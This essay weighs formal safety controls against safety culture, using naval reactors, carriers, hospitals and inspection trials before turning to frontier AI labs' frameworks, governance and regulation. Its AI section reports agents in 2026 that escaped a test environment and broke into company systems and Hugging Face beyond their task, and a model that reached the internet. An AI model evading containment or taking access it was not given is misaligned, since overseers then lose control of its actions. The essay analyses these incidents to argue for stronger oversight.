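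The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins went further in *Issues in safety science* (2014), concluding that nobody could identify real high-reliability organizations well enough to test the theory on them. Part of the problem is the definition. Karlene Roberts, one of the Berkeley researchers, had suggested asking how many times an organization could have failed catastrophically and did not. A company that gets through thousands of ordinary days meets that test, even if it will have a disaster tomorrow. The Berkeley studies are therefore most useful as close descriptions of how people worked, including which formal checks they worked under.

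### Carrier flight decks

The strongest candidate is the aircraft carrier flight deck. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed *Carl Vinson* and *Enterprise* under four captains as the ships trained and crossed the Pacific. They expected the ships to be run by the book but found that they depended heavily on unwritten knowledge. Manuals described single tasks in detail, but none explained how to fit the tasks together. Crews learned that at sea, largely from long-serving chief petty officers, and no two ships did it in quite the same way. The ships performed well even though nearly the entire crew changed every 40 months or so, whereas NR relies on people staying for decades.

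Authority on deck was also looser than the ranks implied. Even the lowest-ranking sailor had to suspend flight operations if he saw certain dangers, without asking anyone first. His superiors might question his judgment afterward, but they did not punish him for being wrong.

The arresting gear, which catches landing aircraft with cables, gives some idea of how well this worked. For each landing, crews set four engines by hand to match the aircraft's weight and speed. By April 1987, *Enterprise* had reached 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that cost an aircraft. From experienced crew members' recollections, Rochlin and colleagues estimated that seriously wrong settings got through about once in a million times across the fleet. Crews did not record errors caught in time, so the researchers could not tell how often the last check had saved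 an aircraft.

Even so, flight decks do not meet any of the three criteria for doing without formal checks. The Navy's manuals, a kind of catalog of past mistakes, told crews what they must never do. Rochlin and colleagues called the norms, procedures and regulations "necessary" but "far from sufficient". As many as a dozen people listened while crews set the arresting gear, and two other stations repeated the settings. Before a deployment, the ship went through months of graded training, and outside evaluators judged its readiness. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training to save money, the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

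The power to stop the deck is also narrow. Leveson and colleagues point out that a junior sailor may abort a landing, which nearly always puts the aircraft into a safer state, but may not improvise a new way to land it. Aborting a landing is more dangerous at a busy airport, where the aircraft can come close to another taking off on a crossing runway. Delegation works well on a carrier partly because the Navy usually keeps other traffic away from the ship.

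Improvisation by crews has also led to disaster. In July 1967 a rocket fired by accident on the deck of USS *Forrestal*, and the fire and exploding bombs killed 134 men. The Navy's investigators found that crews had been connecting the rockets' firing circuits earlier than the rules allowed, in order to launch faster. Some of the ship's officers had agreed to the shortcut without the captain's approval. Those officers knew the work well and had a sensible reason. Under NR's rules they would have had to ask the owner of the requirement, who would not have been responsible for launches.

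Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports, from the Navy's own figures, that the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. By 2015 it had far fewer aircraft, the aircraft were better, and its ships had angled decks and improved landing aids. It had also introduced standard written flight procedures for each type of aircraft in 1961. Losses fell while the Navy was adding rules, though we can't tell from these figures how much the rules contributed.

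### Diablo Canyon

The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California is a standard example of flexible organization because of a 1993 study by Paul Schulman, a political scientist on the Berkeley team. Schulman warned managers against trying to preserve good performance by adding more and more rules, fixing authority and narrowing job descriptions. He thought the plant stayed reliable by managing constant small changes in how its departments worked together.

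*Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, by his colleagues La Porte and Thomas (1993), gives a different view of the same plant, based on more than 100 person-days of observation in 1989 and 1990. The plant had over 4,500 written procedures, and the number was growing by about 10 percent a year. Between 140 and 150 people worked in inspection, radiation protection, document control and similar jobs, at an estimated $100,000 each, or about $15 million a year in total. One of the plant's two reactors earned roughly that much in six days.

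The checking groups reported to at least four levels of management, some of them 200 miles away in San Francisco, so a single manager could not easily hold back bad news. The groups competed to find each other's errors. Engineers from different departments met about 130 times a year to trace faults to their causes. The flexibility that Schulman admired was real, but it operated on top of one of the densest sets of formal controls in American industry.

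La Porte and Thomas had expected the company to resist its regulator or do only the minimum, but one radiation manager met visiting federal inspectors with a written list of the plant's four or five worst problems and asked whether his solutions were working. To some extent, the plant's culture substituted for inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had only two resident inspectors at a site with as many as 2,000 people, so it depended on the plant to report its own faults.

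But the inspectors had also given the plant a reason to be candid, because they usually responded more mildly to problems it reported itself than to ones they discovered. After they found a small mistake in a drawing that engineers had filed seven years earlier, the plant had to pay a substantial fine and recheck all its engineering drawings. Staff at every level admitted, somewhat reluctantly, that they did things they might not do if the inspectors were absent. This is unusually direct evidence of the inspectors' influence, because it came from people who were proud of their plant and thought they were better at finding faults than the government.

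Diablo Canyon is only one plant, and the researchers did not claim it was typical. It had been running for about five years at the time, too short a period to show how well it prevented rare accidents.

### Checklists in intensive care and surgery

Hospitals offer something closer to an experiment, because doctors have strong professional commitment and have traditionally worked without anyone checking each step. In an intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, nurses watched doctors insert catheters into large veins, a common source of deadly blood infections. The doctors followed all the infection-control guidelines only 62 percent of the time, although the steps were simple and undisputed. The hospital then introduced a checklist and let nurses stop a doctor who skipped a step.

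Peter Pronovost, who led that work, took the method to intensive care units across Michigan in the Keystone project. The table compares its results, published in 2006, with those of a similar English program and three studies of surgical checklists.

| Program | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keystone, Michigan | 103 units, before and after, no comparison group | Average infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days |
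| Matching Michigan, England | 215 units, joining in stages but not at random | Adult infections fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days |
| World Health Organization surgical checklist | Eight hospitals in eight countries, before and after | Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent; complications from 11 to 7 percent |
| Ontario surgical checklist | 101 hospitals, three months before and after | Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent; complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent |
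| Norwegian surgical checklist | Two hospitals, with specialties starting in random order | Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent |

Besides using a checklist, each Keystone unit ran a program to improve teamwork and safety culture, chose a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, and received regular reports of its infection rate. The project's results therefore cannot separate the effects of culture from those of control. In 2009, Charles Bosk, Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues, including Pronovost, complained that people had reduced Keystone to a story about a simple piece of paper.

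Matching Michigan copied the package on a national scale, and infections fell by more than half. But they had been falling about as fast before the units received the training. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care also declined. Julian Bion and colleagues, who reported the results in 2013, thought the improvement was probably part of a wider trend in English hospitals, which were already under pressure from national infection campaigns.

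The most useful warning about formal checks comes from a study of Ontario hospitals that David Urbach and colleagues published in 2014. The province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the surgical checklist, and nearly all reported very high use. Neither deaths nor complications changed by a statistically significant amount. The study could have missed a benefit, because its margin of error would allow a fall of up to about 20 percent in the odds of dying, and three months is a short time to learn a new routine. But a surgical team can tick every box without talking to one another, and public reporting of checklist use gives teams a reason to do so.

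The Norwegian trial had the best design of the surgical studies, and complications in it fell by two-fifths, but it covered only two hospitals, where researchers worked closely with the staff. Together, the studies suggest that committed professionals skip important steps when nobody checks, and that a checklist helps much less where people treat it as paperwork.

None of these hospitals came close to working without formal controls. Governments license doctors, examining boards certify specialists, and outside bodies inspect hospitals. The programs changed a further layer of checking, the one at the bedside.

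### Similar hazards under weaker controls

While the Navy ran its reactors, the Army ran small ones intended for remote bases. One was SL-1 in Idaho, whose accident NR later used in its training. On the night of January 3, 1961, three servicemen were reassembling its control rod drives after a shutdown. One of them lifted the central rod about 20 inches by hand, when the job required about four. The reactor's power surged within milliseconds, and the explosion killed all three.

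SL-1 had trained operators and written instructions. But its design meant that pulling out one rod could start the reactor, and the instructions did not make this danger clear. Operators knew that the rods sometimes stuck and that strips of neutron-absorbing metal in the core were deteriorating, yet the reactor kept running. No engineer supervised the night shift. Investigators found that the Army, the Atomic Energy Commission and the contractor had not been clear about who was responsible for safety. These weaknesses were in design review, technical ownership and supervision, all of which NR controls tightly. One accident among eight Army reactors is a small sample, and nobody knows why the man pulled the rod so far.

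The Soviet navy is a larger comparison, with worse results. In July 1961 the submarine *K-19* lost cooling water from a reactor in the North Atlantic. It had no backup cooling system, so crew members entered the reactor compartment and welded one together from spare parts. The repair worked, but eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. Nine sailors died after a reactor accident on *K-27* in 1968. In August 1985, workers near Vladivostok lifted the reactor lid of *K-431* too far after refueling, which pulled out the control rods and caused an explosion that killed ten men.

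The crew of *K-19* showed great personal commitment, which they needed because the Soviet navy had accepted the submarine without a safety system it should have had before sailing. An inspector with the power to refuse delivery would have protected them better than their courage did.

This comparison has obvious problems because Soviet designers often chose more powerful reactors, industry worked to political deadlines, and secrecy kept crews from learning about one another's accidents. The Soviet navy also had plenty of regulations, inspectors and examinations on paper. The comparison is therefore mostly between NR's checks, which could stop a submarine, and Soviet checks, which gave way to the schedule. It provides little evidence about an organization with no rules at all, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that dedicated crews are enough.

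### Randomized trials of inspection

Inspection is the only formal control that researchers have tested by random assignment on a large scale. California's workplace safety agency used to choose some businesses in high-hazard industries at random for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of the inspected businesses with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. They reported in *Science* in 2012 that inspections cut injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. They found no sign that the inspected businesses lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

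In 2023 the same three economists published a study of a federal program that had also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a reduction of about 9 percent. This is much firmer evidence of cause and effect than the history of any single organization. But the effect is modest, and the studies measured workplace injuries, which had been a poor guide to the risk of an explosion at Texas City.

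Who pays the inspector also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a trial in which some auditors were randomly assigned to factories, paid from a central fund and subject to surprise checks on their readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for smoke particles, when the true figure was 59 percent. The new rules cut false passes by about 80 percent, and the factories then polluted less. In a later trial by the same team, increasing inspections without changing much else had little effect on average pollution, because an inspection's effect depends on what happens to the factory afterward.

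These businesses had ordinary levels of commitment, so the trials don't show how much an inspector would add at a place like NR. The Diablo Canyon staff's account suggests that an inspector would still add something.

### The case for fewer rules

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, argues that many organizations have far too many rules. He thinks experienced workers keep a plant safe by adapting to situations the rule writers did not foresee. Managers who respond to every accident with another procedure, he says, treat workers as the problem, and the paperwork ends up protecting the company legally more than it keeps anyone safe.

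In 2018 he and his colleagues Drew Rae, David Provan and David Weber named this surplus "safety clutter", meaning work done in the name of safety that does nothing for the safety of the actual job. It builds up because departments duplicate one another's forms, rules for dangerous tasks spread to harmless ones, and writers specify more detail than anyone needs. It survives because removing a safety rule feels riskier than keeping it. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later collection of research on these organizations, repeats an old story about a gun crew in which one soldier stood still throughout the drill. Nobody knew why until a First World War veteran explained that the soldier's job had been to hold the horses.

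Unnecessary checks can do harm. People who sign pointless forms every day get used to signing without reading, and some former submarine officers said this kind of unrealistic demand led to cheating on nuclear exams.

Dekker's best-known evidence comes from Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain. Around 2015, his team divided about 30 stores into three groups. One group kept the company's safety procedures, another dropped them, and the third dropped them and got help working out its own approach. The researchers reported that injuries did not rise in the stores without the procedures, and that the stores that had help did best.

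The trial deserves credit for testing an idea that most companies would be afraid to try, but it removed only the company's own rules. Australian law still required forklift drivers to hold licenses, employers to provide safe workplaces and stores to report serious injuries, and government inspectors could still visit. Researchers were also observing the stores. A small trial can easily miss a moderate increase in injuries. Suppose each group of ten stores normally has 40 injuries a year. Chance alone would often move that number anywhere between 28 and 52, so a true increase of a quarter, to 50, could pass unnoticed. No supermarket trial can measure the risk of a catastrophe, because supermarket hazards do not cause catastrophes.

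*The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), a critique of the wider "New View" of safety to which Dekker belongs, argues that the New View claims more than the science supports. Hopkins makes a more practical objection in the summaries collected as *Professor Andrew Hopkins' Working Papers*. He argues that telling people to manage risk gives them very little guidance when they have to decide, so companies should assess the risk in advance and set a rule. At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London in 2005, a gauge stuck while gasoline was flowing into a tank, the emergency cutoff failed, and the overflow exploded. An operator in that position is safer with a fixed maximum filling time than with an instruction to use his judgment.

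The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A requirement with a recorded reason and an owner, like NR's, is much less likely to become clutter than one that a committee added after an accident and then forgot. Dekker makes a strong case against unowned rules for low-hazard work, but his evidence does not cover the rules that stop a reactor from going critical by accident.

### What a missing counterexample is worth

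The law prevents most organizations that might succeed without formal checks from trying. An American company that ran a power reactor without licensed operators and federal inspection would be committing a crime, and airlines, refineries and passenger ships face similar requirements in most countries. Even if some group could run a reactor safely for 50 years on safety culture alone, nobody would find out, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that it cannot be done.

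Deep-sea tourism was one of a few gaps in the law. The Washington State company OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in *Titan*, a submersible with an experimental carbon-fiber hull. It operated in international waters and declined to have an independent body certify the vessel. In a 2019 blog post, it argued that most accidents came from operators' mistakes, which certification did not address, and that safety depended on constant effort and "a focused corporate culture". Stockton Rush, the chief executive, believed this enough to pilot the dives himself.

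*Titan* imploded in June 2023, killing Rush and four others. After a two-year investigation, the US Coast Guard blamed inadequate design, testing and maintenance, and reported that the company had used the threat of firing to silence staff who raised concerns. In 2018 the company fired its director of marine operations after he objected that nobody had properly inspected the hull. Outside specialists also warned it in writing that year.

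OceanGate had a bad safety culture, so its failure does not prove that a good culture would have failed without checks. But its leader was sincere and the company described its culture confidently, so without an outside inspector its passengers had no way to tell that the culture was bad.

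## Belief in AI risk and formal checks at frontier AI labs

Unlike OceanGate's chief executive, who thought his submersible was safe, the people who run the leading AI companies say openly that their products might not be. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of their employees took the job because they share that worry. If strong belief in a risk can replace formal checks anywhere, it should be able to at these companies.

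These companies think that as long as nobody knows the right rules, a lot depends on careful people who have room to use their judgment, but none of them claims that belief in AI risk is enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for binding laws, and its president, Daniela Amodei, writes in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith".

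### The case for judgment

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) starts from the idea that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it. Whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. These things are hard to write down as fixed limits. Anthropic admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will then be needed.

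Unlike NR, which has 27 designs to draw on, an AI lab may be writing rules for a kind of system that did not exist the year before. For example, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests with a safety margin, so that a model would pass only if one built with about six times the effective computing power would also be safe. A year later, the company said its testing methods could not confidently establish any such margin.

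People who care can also act before any rule requires it. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Worried staff should also be more likely to speak up. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, likes this but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they fit in.

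Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that AI is too new for established safety methods. They studied disasters such as *Challenger* and Three Mile Island and concluded that people had usually known about the hazards beforehand but had not acted on them. The conditions they warn about, which people can recognize without new science, include constant rush, habitual suppression of bad news, and safety work done for show.

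I think they are right about organizations but less persuasive about technical limits. Nobody can learn from studying *Challenger* which test would catch a model that hides its abilities, and Kroll and colleagues set aside the speculative catastrophes that worry the labs most. Still, the technology's novelty excuses a company only for not knowing where to set a limit, not for leaving unclear who sets it, who must sign, or who has to hear about an objection.

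### Anthropic's six-week delay

The best evidence of conviction about AI risk is a delay that Amodei announced on November 30, 2026. Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) than it had at the time. It especially wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it.

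*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay stating that no incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, prompted the pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards catch up. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones.

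The training delay is real evidence, because Anthropic did more than its published policy seems to have required, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei's view that six weeks is very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart in the race.

It is unclear how much the delay improves safety, and smaller-scale research continued during it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls it a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

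Anthropic also set the higher standard itself and will decide when it has met it. In September, after Amodei called for slowing down in an earlier essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A company that is ahead can pause more easily than one that is struggling. The delay shows what Anthropic's leaders did in November 2026, but it is much weaker evidence of what they or their successors would do if a rival were ahead and money were short.

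### The rules the companies have written

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a *safety framework*, a plan that names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards each one requires. Eleven other companies have since published one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI.

Anthropic's version of July 2026 has several such thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic will treat a model as having crossed it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If a normal year makes training nine times as effective, a doubled year makes it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). Once a model crosses this threshold, at least one disinterested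 outside expert must review the company's assessment of risk.

The company publishes that assessment as a *risk report*, with some passages removed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for August 2026, divides the question of whether its models might secretly work against people into eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong and describes the review done before staff may use a new model. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

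This comes close to a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer has to show this, so a regulator or reviewer doesn't have to prove that the system is dangerous.

Anthropic's third document is a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments", and the company grades itself on them. One goal was to build an internal method for breaking its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic recorded that goal as complete on October 6, 2026, nearly three months early, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

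OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous abilities as High or Critical. On September 1, 2026, the company announced that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the rating requires stronger safeguards.

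Later that month OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

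OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the most concrete controls. OpenAI now reviews a model before staff can use it outside research, and again before release. Frontier models train without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. When someone orders a halt, a central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds. This specific limit is more useful than a general promise to stop when something looks wrong, because anyone with access can time it.

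The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines *critical capability levels* and sets warning thresholds below them. When a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it outside Google. For some levels, such as those for AI that could speed up AI research, it also reviews a safety case before large-scale use inside Google.

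### Who can overrule whom

| Company and version of its rules | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Chief executive or a deputy, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can delay a release |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Internal safety and compliance councils | Google's senior management |

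Staff committees at these companies mostly advise. At OpenAI, the person who accepts the remaining risk is also responsible for revenue. Anthropic requires a second signature, from the officer in charge of its policy, but that officer is also an employee.

Anthropic has an unusual body above its management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and are meant to choose a majority of the board. According to Anthropic's public log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026), the trust gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewer. This gives the trustees good information, but if they disliked what they read, their main remedy would be to change the directors, which is a slow way to stop a training run.

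All three companies have also left themselves room to do less if their competitors do less. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others took similar steps. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, whatever anyone else did. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

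Anthropic's reason is serious. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. But this argument is most persuasive to people who are sure they are the careful ones. A company with strong convictions can always conclude that pausing would make the world more dangerous. In this case, strong belief doesn't replace the formal rule and may even give the company a reason to drop it.

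### Lapses by people who believed in the danger

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI's chief scientist had led the team with him, so senior people at the company believed in the project.

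Anthropic reviewed its own first year under its policy and published four shortfalls in October 2024:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy.
- It left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.
- It did not design one set of tests to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that none of these four faults had added more than minimal risk, which is plausible, and few companies publish such a list. In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed or clarified the policy, for example by allowing six months between tests instead of three. In the remaining case, the third, the fix was mainly to do the work differently.

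In May 2025, Anthropic similarly amended a footnote so that its next level of security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it announced that it had put that level into effect. The company called the revision minor, and the old wording may well have been unrealistic. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a change like this is sensible or just convenient when the same company writes the rule, asks for the change and approves it.

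Google's lapse was publishing the first safety document on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks after making the model available in March 2025. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused the company of breaking a pledge it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google, which had labeled the model experimental at launch, replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

Unlike those failures of paperwork and budgeting, the incidents of 2026 were failures to contain a model. In July OpenAI revealed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from a test area. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company was testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately reduced. By its account, the agents got around the controls that isolated them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face,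 a site where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They did it to get information that would help with their task.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that similar, less severe incidents have also happened at Anthropic. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same flaws could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

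OpenAI paused some of its training in August (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*) and announced work on securing its research environments (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). About a month later, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20 and resumed on October 1.

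OpenAI's 11-day stop was costly but probably the right decision, and the company disclosed it. By September everyone involved had every reason to be alert, but a model still got out of bounds. OpenAI then chose to train with no live connection at all, a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone being alert.

In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had worked for three and a half years and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework. In an essay published that month in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and argued that such errors get more dangerous as the technology becomes more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who "try to make good choices".

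Robinson blamed the lapses on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, an AFP report in Japan Today. Those who argue for relying on judgment recommend more or less the same qualities. He wanted redundant layers of safeguards, as in aviation and nuclear power, so that an ordinary human mistake would not lead to disaster. He had overseen the safety reports on 12 product launches, so he knew the existing checks firsthand. This is one man's account, and he had just left, but his complaint fits the sequence of events that summer well.

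### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The case for judgment depends on worried people speaking up and the company tolerating it. Events at OpenAI tested this in the same weeks. On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, the researchers published a letter to the company's safety bodies.

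OpenAI replied that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave no further details.

Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

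Both accounts could be partly true. An evaluator inside a company sees security details and trade secrets, and an employee with good motives can still break a reasonable rule about them. Nobody outside the company can tell whether these three did without seeing the messages and the policy.

The effect on other people doesn't depend on who was right. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes a letter in which the researchers wrote that OpenAI's communication about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". An engineer who gets a question from METR now has a reason to ask a lawyer first or give a shorter answer. Outside evaluators learn a good deal from such conversations, so their access can shrink even if no company formally withdraws it.

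The dispute also had no neutral judge. OpenAI made the policy, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty, and the researchers could appeal only to OpenAI's own bodies. Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA had also assured its staff that they were free to object.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal obligations. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But the developer still writes the framework, and may change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Because the state enforces rules that companies write for themselves, companies have some incentive to promise less.

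The law also protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. This whistleblower protection probably would not cover an employee who spoke to a private evaluator such as METR.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

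Illinois went further with a law signed in July 2026, the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The requirement takes effect in 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

How much those audits find will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely largely on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the second, they get more confidential information and look at the whole company, including models that only its staff use. The highest level would let them rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. An Illinois audit at the first level would probably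 have missed the reduced safeguards in OpenAI's internal tests, because the risk came from how the company ran an experiment and not from anything it sold.

The European Union regulates culture directly through the AI Act's code of practice for makers of general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", and the code lists signs of one, such as leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, room to challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they feel comfortable raising concerns.

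The survey is an attempt to check culture with a formal control, and it is at least harder to fake than a speech by the chief executive. A company could still score well by hiring agreeable people. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, but it would struggle to prove that a culture was unhealthy until something had gone wrong.

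The draft SAFE AI Act in the United States Congress would deal most directly with the question of access. Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI has promised to admit them, but both did so by choice and could change the terms. The draft would put government evaluators inside the companies by law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. It would also create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. The draft had one Republican backer in early December 2026, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

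## Which naval controls would fit a frontier AI lab

In October 2003, two months after the *Columbia* investigators reported, NR's director, Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman, told a House committee how his program kept its reactors safe. He suggested that NASA might benefit from some of NR's practices, but he did not prescribe a solution (*Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, 2003). His caution applies even more to AI labs, which have less in common with NR than NASA does. A lab could adopt some of the naval controls on its own, but others would need a new law or knowledge about AI that nobody has yet.

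### Names and written requirements

A lab could start by making one person responsible for each frontier model, from the plan for its training run until the company withdraws the model and destroys or locks away its weights. That person would sign the plan, the containment arrangements, the safety assessment and the release. NR kept its project officers in place for years, but a model can be out of date within a year, so the lab would have to assign the person to the model rather than to a post. Someone might still be responsible for a two-year-old model while a colleague trained the newest one.

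The responsible person needs the power to delay the run, because otherwise the signature is a formality. The chief executive could keep final authority, as NR's director does, but would have to overrule a named person in writing. Staff turnover is the main obstacle. NR could expect its engineers to still be there when the results of their decisions appeared, while AI researchers often change employers. A written handover would help a little if the successor had to list the known problems and sign for them.

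AI agents now do much of the work at these companies, which creates a newer difficulty. Rickover's idea of responsibility assumed a person with a career and a conscience. Retraining an agent or shutting it down doesn't make it answerable for what it did, so a person has to sign for its work. If one engineer supervised 50 agents that each made 20 code changes a day, checking all 1,000 changes in an eight-hour day would leave her about 29 seconds for each.

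She could instead examine 60 changes at random, which would take five hours at five minutes each. If 5 percent of changes were faulty, she would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Sampling would give her a fair idea of the general quality of the agents' work, but it would probably miss a single change that opened a hole in the containment. She should therefore be accountable mainly for the limits on what the agents can access or change without a human's approval.

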